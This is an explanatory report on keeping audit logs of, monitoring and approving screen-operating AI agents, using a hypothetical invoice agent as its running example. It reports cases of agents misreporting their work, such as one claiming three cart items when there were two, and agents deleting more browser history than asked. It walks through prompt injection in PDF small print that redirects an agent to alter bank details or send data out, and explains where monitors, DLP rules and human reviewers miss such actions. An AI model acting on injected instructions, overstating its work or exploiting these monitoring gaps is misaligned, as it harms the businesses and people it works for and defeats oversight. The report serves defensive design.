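The law already requires some organisations to keep audit records. In the United States, the security rule under HIPAA, the main health privacy law, has applied to most hospitals, clinics and insurers since April 2005. It requires them to have ways to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information, and to give each user a unique identifier.

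Suppose a clinic uses an agent to copy appointment details into an insurer's portal from an old patient-records program that has no API. If the agent uses a receptionist's login, the program will log every record the agent opens under the receptionist's name, and the clinic won't be able to tell from the log which of them opened a patient's file. Giving the agent its own account would fix this, but the clinic would still need the harness transcript to show who started each job.

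The HIPAA rule requires organisations to examine records as well as keep them. This would have been difficult with Cowork in March, when its history was spread across employees' computers. It is easier now, but if customers turn on Anthropic's HIPAA settings, their transcripts are kept for only 30 days instead of six years. The Compliance API also doesn't return their local Claude in Chrome sessions. HIPAA sets no specific retention period for activity logs, although it requires organisations to keep certain compliance documents for six years. A clinic that wants to investigate older events should export its transcripts every month.

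A replay of the clinic's agent would include screenshots of patients' records, so the evidence would itself be health information that the clinic must protect. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the same tension with European privacy law, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, but they don't offer a worked-out solution.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The logging rule in the EU's AI Act, Article 12, doesn't apply yet. It will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, as mcpblog's *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026) explains. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, let the provider monitor the system after selling it, and let the organisation using it monitor its operation. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

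These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them days beforehand. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

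The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list doesn't include paying suppliers. Berschadski also describes a browser agent that scans professional networking sites for promising candidates and creates files on them in a recruitment system. That agent might be high-risk, because recruitment is on the list. From December 2027, a company using such an agent in the EU may therefore have to keep logs of what the agent does.

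Copilot Studio's replay would probably supply enough detail about what that agent did, but an administrator would have to extend its retention period from the default seven days to at least six months. Article 12 doesn't expressly require a tamper-evident log, and for most systems it doesn't require the log to name the person behind each action. If a rejected candidate asked who had told the agent to leave them out, a log that met the legal minimum might not contain the answer.

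## Monitoring the screen while the agent works

Even a complete, signed record of the invoice agent's session might reach an investigator only after the money is gone. The company could also watch the agent's screen while it works and step in when something looks wrong. This needs no cooperation from the portal's developers and works with any program that has a display, including the old accounting program.

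### Recording, detection and prevention

A monitor can store screenshots as evidence, send an alert, or hold an action until it passes a check. The table applies each option to two actions that small print in a PDF might cause the agent to take.

| Monitoring | Change supplier 4471's bank account | Upload the supplier list to an attacker's site |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Shows how the change happened, once somebody looks | Shows what left the company |
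| Detection | Staff can restore the old account before the next payment | The list has already gone |
| Prevention | The portal never receives the change | The list stays in the company |

An alert is more useful for a change to a supplier's bank details, because the change itself doesn't move any money. If the company pays suppliers on Fridays, an alert on Tuesday gives staff three days to restore the old details. Gong and colleagues point out that a check made after an action can be more precise, because it can examine the result, but it can't prevent irreversible harm.

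### Recorded administrator sessions

Companies already monitor some staff this way, mainly system administrators. They use privileged access management (PAM), software that controls powerful accounts. An administrator typically logs in to a PAM gateway, which fetches the server's password from a vault, opens the remote session without revealing the password, and records the screen and keystrokes. Supervisors can replay the recording, and many products let them watch live and end the session.

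The company could route the invoice agent through the same kind of gateway. The recording would then be stored on a server where neither the agent nor the clerk could edit it, and security staff could disconnect the agent immediately.

Some PAM products also block listed commands. Like other keystroke rules, this works fairly well in a text terminal but poorly in a graphical session, where the product has only images, window titles and keystrokes. Recording works partly by deterrence, which has no effect on an agent that is following instructions in a PDF's small print.

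### Data loss prevention for agents

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects information leaving a company. It checks what people copy, upload, email or type into web forms against rules about sensitive data. International bank account numbers, for example, contain check digits, so a program can recognise them with few mistakes. Depending on the rule, the software logs the transfer, blocks it or warns the employee.

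Google includes data loss prevention (DLP) in Chrome Enterprise Premium, the paid version of its browser for companies. Berschadski says it applies the same policies to agents as to employees and inspects agents' data flows in real time. It can block transfers of personal data, financial data or intellectual property to public language models. Administrators can also control browser extensions to stop them from scraping pages without permission. Berschadski gives no figures for how often these controls work.

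A DLP rule about bank account numbers could stop the agent from uploading the supplier list to an outside site, but it would not stop the change to supplier 4471's account, because account numbers belong in the bank details form. The rule may also miss account numbers in the agent's screenshots, because the harness sends these to the model's provider as images, which a rule that only matches text can't check.

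### From a screenshot to a block

A pattern-matching rule can't determine whether an action fits the agent's task, so some products use a second model for this. Parker describes two checks in Chrome. When the agent opens a page, a classifier looks for text meant to manipulate the agent, while the agent's model plans the next step. If the classifier finds any, Chrome blocks actions based on that text. Once the step is planned, another model, the User Alignment Critic, compares the proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. After a veto, the planning model gets feedback, and after repeated failures Chrome can return control to the user.

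The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, so an attacker's text can't influence it directly. Anthropic uses a similar design in the auto mode of its programming agent, Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This suits programming because a command usually states what it will do, whereas "Click at (246, 1023)" doesn't show what the click will do. A monitor for a screen-operating agent therefore needs either the screenshot, which may contain the attacker's text, or a trustworthy description of the button.

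The check also takes time. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) measured a median of 5.1 seconds per action for a fast model running in the cloud. Suppose such a monitor runs alongside the invoice agent without holding each click until the check finishes. The agent clicks "Save" on the bank details page at 10:22:30, the portal records the change a second later, and the alert arrives at 10:22:35.

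If the harness waits for a monitor's verdict before every click, it can block an unwanted change before it happens, but a dozen checks add about a minute to the minute it takes to enter an invoice. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, DeAction, that reduces the delay by checking each action quickly and analysing only the doubtful ones in depth. In live tests, the quick check cleared 45% of actions in an average of 3.2 seconds. Across all actions, monitoring took an average of 7.2 seconds of a 28.1-second step.

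The company could save more time by holding only the clicks that change something, but these are hard to identify. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a "Send" button might transfer money or only open a confirmation box. An approved click can also go wrong if the screen changes before the agent clicks, so the system in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) blocks a click when the window layout no longer matches the last screenshot.

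A monitor can act before the final click. Zhang and colleagues define an "intervention window" that opens with the first action that can't be explained by any legitimate reading of the user's request and closes with the action that commits the violation. For the invoice agent, the window would open when the agent goes to edit supplier 4471's bank details and close when it clicks "Save". Even a slow monitor may be able to prevent the violation if it detects the early steps.

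A monitor that acts too early can interrupt harmless tasks, because they also include steps such as opening an app. Zhang and colleagues tested an older monitor, OS-Sentinel, that treats early signs of risk as unsafe. It interrupted 57.1% of harmless runs but blocked only 39.3% of the steps that committed a violation.

### How accurate automated judges are

Three studies from 2026 measured how well models identify bad actions before an agent carries them out. Ning and colleagues had people label 2,264 actions from agents working on websites and desktops. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan used 324 labelled desktop actions in *OSGuard*. Zhang and colleagues used 210 harmful runs on simulated phones, each paired with a harmless run that performed the same operations with the user's permission.

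| Study | Best judge | Bad actions caught | Harmless work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | DeAction with GPT-5.1 Thinking | 76.8% | About 7% of actions |
| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | About 69% | About 4% of actions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 7.6% of runs |

The approximate figures follow from the reported precision and other scores. Zhang and colleagues tested a newer model but also gave it detailed rules for each application, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

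A judge's score depends heavily on the test. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, DeAction caught 74% of the bad actions in Ning and colleagues' test set but only 21% of the unsafe actions in Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's. Ning and colleagues found that failures were easiest to identify when the agent was obeying an attacker's instructions, because those instructions are visible on the screen. In their live tests, DeAction cut the success rate of attacks on a Claude agent from 60% to 6%.

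Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan instead studied ordinary mistakes, with no attacker involved. They ran 45 tasks that the agent could finish safely or unsafely. In one, a user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history, and the unsafe way deletes other sites' entries too. Without a monitor, the agent finished 17 of the tasks unsafely. With the best judge checking every action, it finished 15 unsafely. The judge turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it.

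The invoice company should therefore expect a monitor to be better at stopping the fraudulent bank details than at noticing €1,840 typed instead of €1,480. A wrong figure looks like normal work unless the monitor compares it with the PDF or the manager's approval.

Such comparisons require a memory of earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues' own monitor keeps one running note of what the user authorised and another of instructions that came from the screen. They tested it on 35 pairs of identical actions, one authorised and one not. The monitor judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs, compared with 7 when they removed the notes.

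Judging a finished run may be easier than judging one in progress. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a model's verdicts matched those of two human reviewers on 202 of the 210 runs where the humans agreed with each other. But the reviewers had safety criteria written for each case. A verdict on a finished run can also only help detect unsafe actions, since it comes too late to prevent them.

### What false alarms do to the alert queue

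Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when harm is rare. Suppose a large company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of harmful sessions and raises a false alarm in 2% of harmless ones. On an average day, it would flag about 200 harmless sessions and 9 or 10 harmful ones.

**True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5**

**False alerts: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200**

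**Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 200) ≈ 4.5%**

About 21 of every 22 alerts would be false. At five minutes each, reviewing the alerts would take more than 17 hours a day. Staff would have good reason to start dismissing alerts quickly, and might dismiss a real one.

At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured for their best judge, the same company would get about 760 false alerts a day, and only 1.2% of its alerts would be real. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the researchers designed their harmless runs to resemble the harmful ones, and most real sessions would be easier to recognize as harmless.

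False alarms also accumulate within a session. If a monitor wrongly flags 7% of harmless actions and processing an invoice takes 12 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.93^12, or about 58%, assuming the errors are independent. Routine clicks are probably easier to judge than the actions in Ning and colleagues' test set. In their live tests without attacks, agents completed about as many tasks with DeAction as without it.

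A company can tune its monitor to raise fewer false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more dangerous actions. In Anthropic's measurements on its programming agent, a fast first filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check reduced false alarms to 0.4%, but the system then missed 17% of dangerous actions, a figure based on only 52 real cases.

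False alarms do less damage if the monitor blocks the action and tells the agent why, instead of sending every alert to a person, because the agent can then try another way. Agents corrected 78% of the actions that DeAction flagged. Claude Code involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Harmful sessions may also become rarer as models improve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by Trajectory Labs in which, with no monitor, prompt injections succeeded 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company using a more resistant model would suffer fewer successful attacks, but an even larger share of its alerts would be false.

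### Human approval

The company could instead require the clerk to approve each action. A person who reads every request carefully may catch errors that a classifier misses, but few people keep reading carefully. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. When Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a programming task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

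Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk handling real payments. Other research supports the general finding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to allow everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe.

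Small studies suggest that people supervising screen-operating agents often miss errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 people to supervise an agent in a browser. In one task, which was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a clearer display, which helped another 12 people find errors faster but barely improved their accuracy and left them more confident in the errors they missed. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that human supervision helped agents avoid deceptive web designs but narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

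Approval is most useful for rare, irreversible steps. The clerk might enter 40 invoices a day but change a supplier's bank account only once a month, so a request to change one would stand out. People also seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. The clerk could therefore approve a list of the day's invoices and amounts at the start, and the harness could interrupt only for something outside that list.

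OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For example, a clerk can check a request that reads "Change supplier 4471's bank account to one ending 0932", whereas "Allow click?" gives no details to check. These details should not come from the agent's own account of its work, which can be wrong. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant read in the agent's log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

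Berschadski says that Chrome requires a person's approval before the agent finalises a contract, submits a financial transaction or sends a mass email. Parker, writing earlier, says that the agent needs confirmation before it visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, but says only that it "will try to pause" before a payment or message. A company should therefore test whether the agent stops at the step that matters to the company.

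Copilot Studio can email a reviewer when its agent detects potentially harmful instructions. Microsoft warns that a reviewer who didn't start the run likely can't see its activity, and so can't properly verify the request. If the company chose the finance manager as reviewer, so that a second person checked the clerk's agent, the manager would likely have to decide without seeing what the agent had done. If nobody answers within the time limit, the run stops, which is safer than letting it continue.

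The same feature can ask for help when an instruction is ambiguous. Microsoft says in its FAQ that a model's behaviour triggers these requests, so they may not appear when a person would want them. It tells customers not to rely on the requests as a fail-safe or to enforce their own rules.

### Other people's data on the screen

Screen monitoring captures everything on the display, including material unrelated to the task. If the invoice agent works on the clerk's desktop, the captured images may include suppliers' bank details, a customer's complaint and a colleague's message about sick leave. When someone uses Microsoft's agent through a chat, it also posts screenshots there, so this material can end up in the chat history.

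The agent's model provider usually receives the screenshots already, so a cloud monitor from the same provider exposes little more, but one from a different provider gives a second company access. Zhang and colleagues built their monitor to run on the phone, so the screenshots stay there. A compressed version took a median of 4.7 seconds per action, about the same as the cloud model. It blocked 71.4% of violating steps, compared with the cloud model's 95.5%, and interrupted 14.3% of harmless runs, nearly twice the cloud model's rate.

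Giving the agent a dedicated machine with only the portal open keeps colleagues' messages out of the images. OpenAI advises companies to keep the references and decisions that a reviewer needs, and to minimise or redact sensitive content. The company could, for example, delete most images after a few days and keep only those from flagged steps and from each click on "Save". It needs the "Save" images because the monitor would probably not have flagged the €1,840 invoice.

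### When an old program offers no other control

OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls, such as a policy that blocks every payment above a threshold, from advisory checks, such as a review model that flags ambiguous cases and recommends that a person look at them. It says advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. The accuracy figures support this, because a judge that catches 95.5% of violations is useful but still misses some, and a fraudster who sends enough PDFs may need only one to get through.

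The company can follow this advice in the supplier portal by giving the agent an invoice-only account. The old accounting program is harder to protect. If it gives every user the same permissions and stores its records in a file on the same computer, the company has no narrower role to assign and no web requests to check. Monitoring may then be the only control that examines entries as the agent makes them.

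OpenAI's position allows a company to use a monitor for mistakes that it can tolerate and repair. If the company copies its accounting file every night, it can undo a day of wrong entries. It can't count on getting a payment back, so it should keep payments out of the agent's reach. The accounting program could write a payment file, which an employee would check and upload to the bank. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and the bank's approval step is closer to the payment than anything on the agent's screen.

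Some old programs might send payments directly, with no later step where anyone could stop them. A monitor would then be the only protection against an irreversible loss, so the company should leave those payments to a person. Microsoft's FAQ also says its screen-operating tool isn't intended for making financial transactions.
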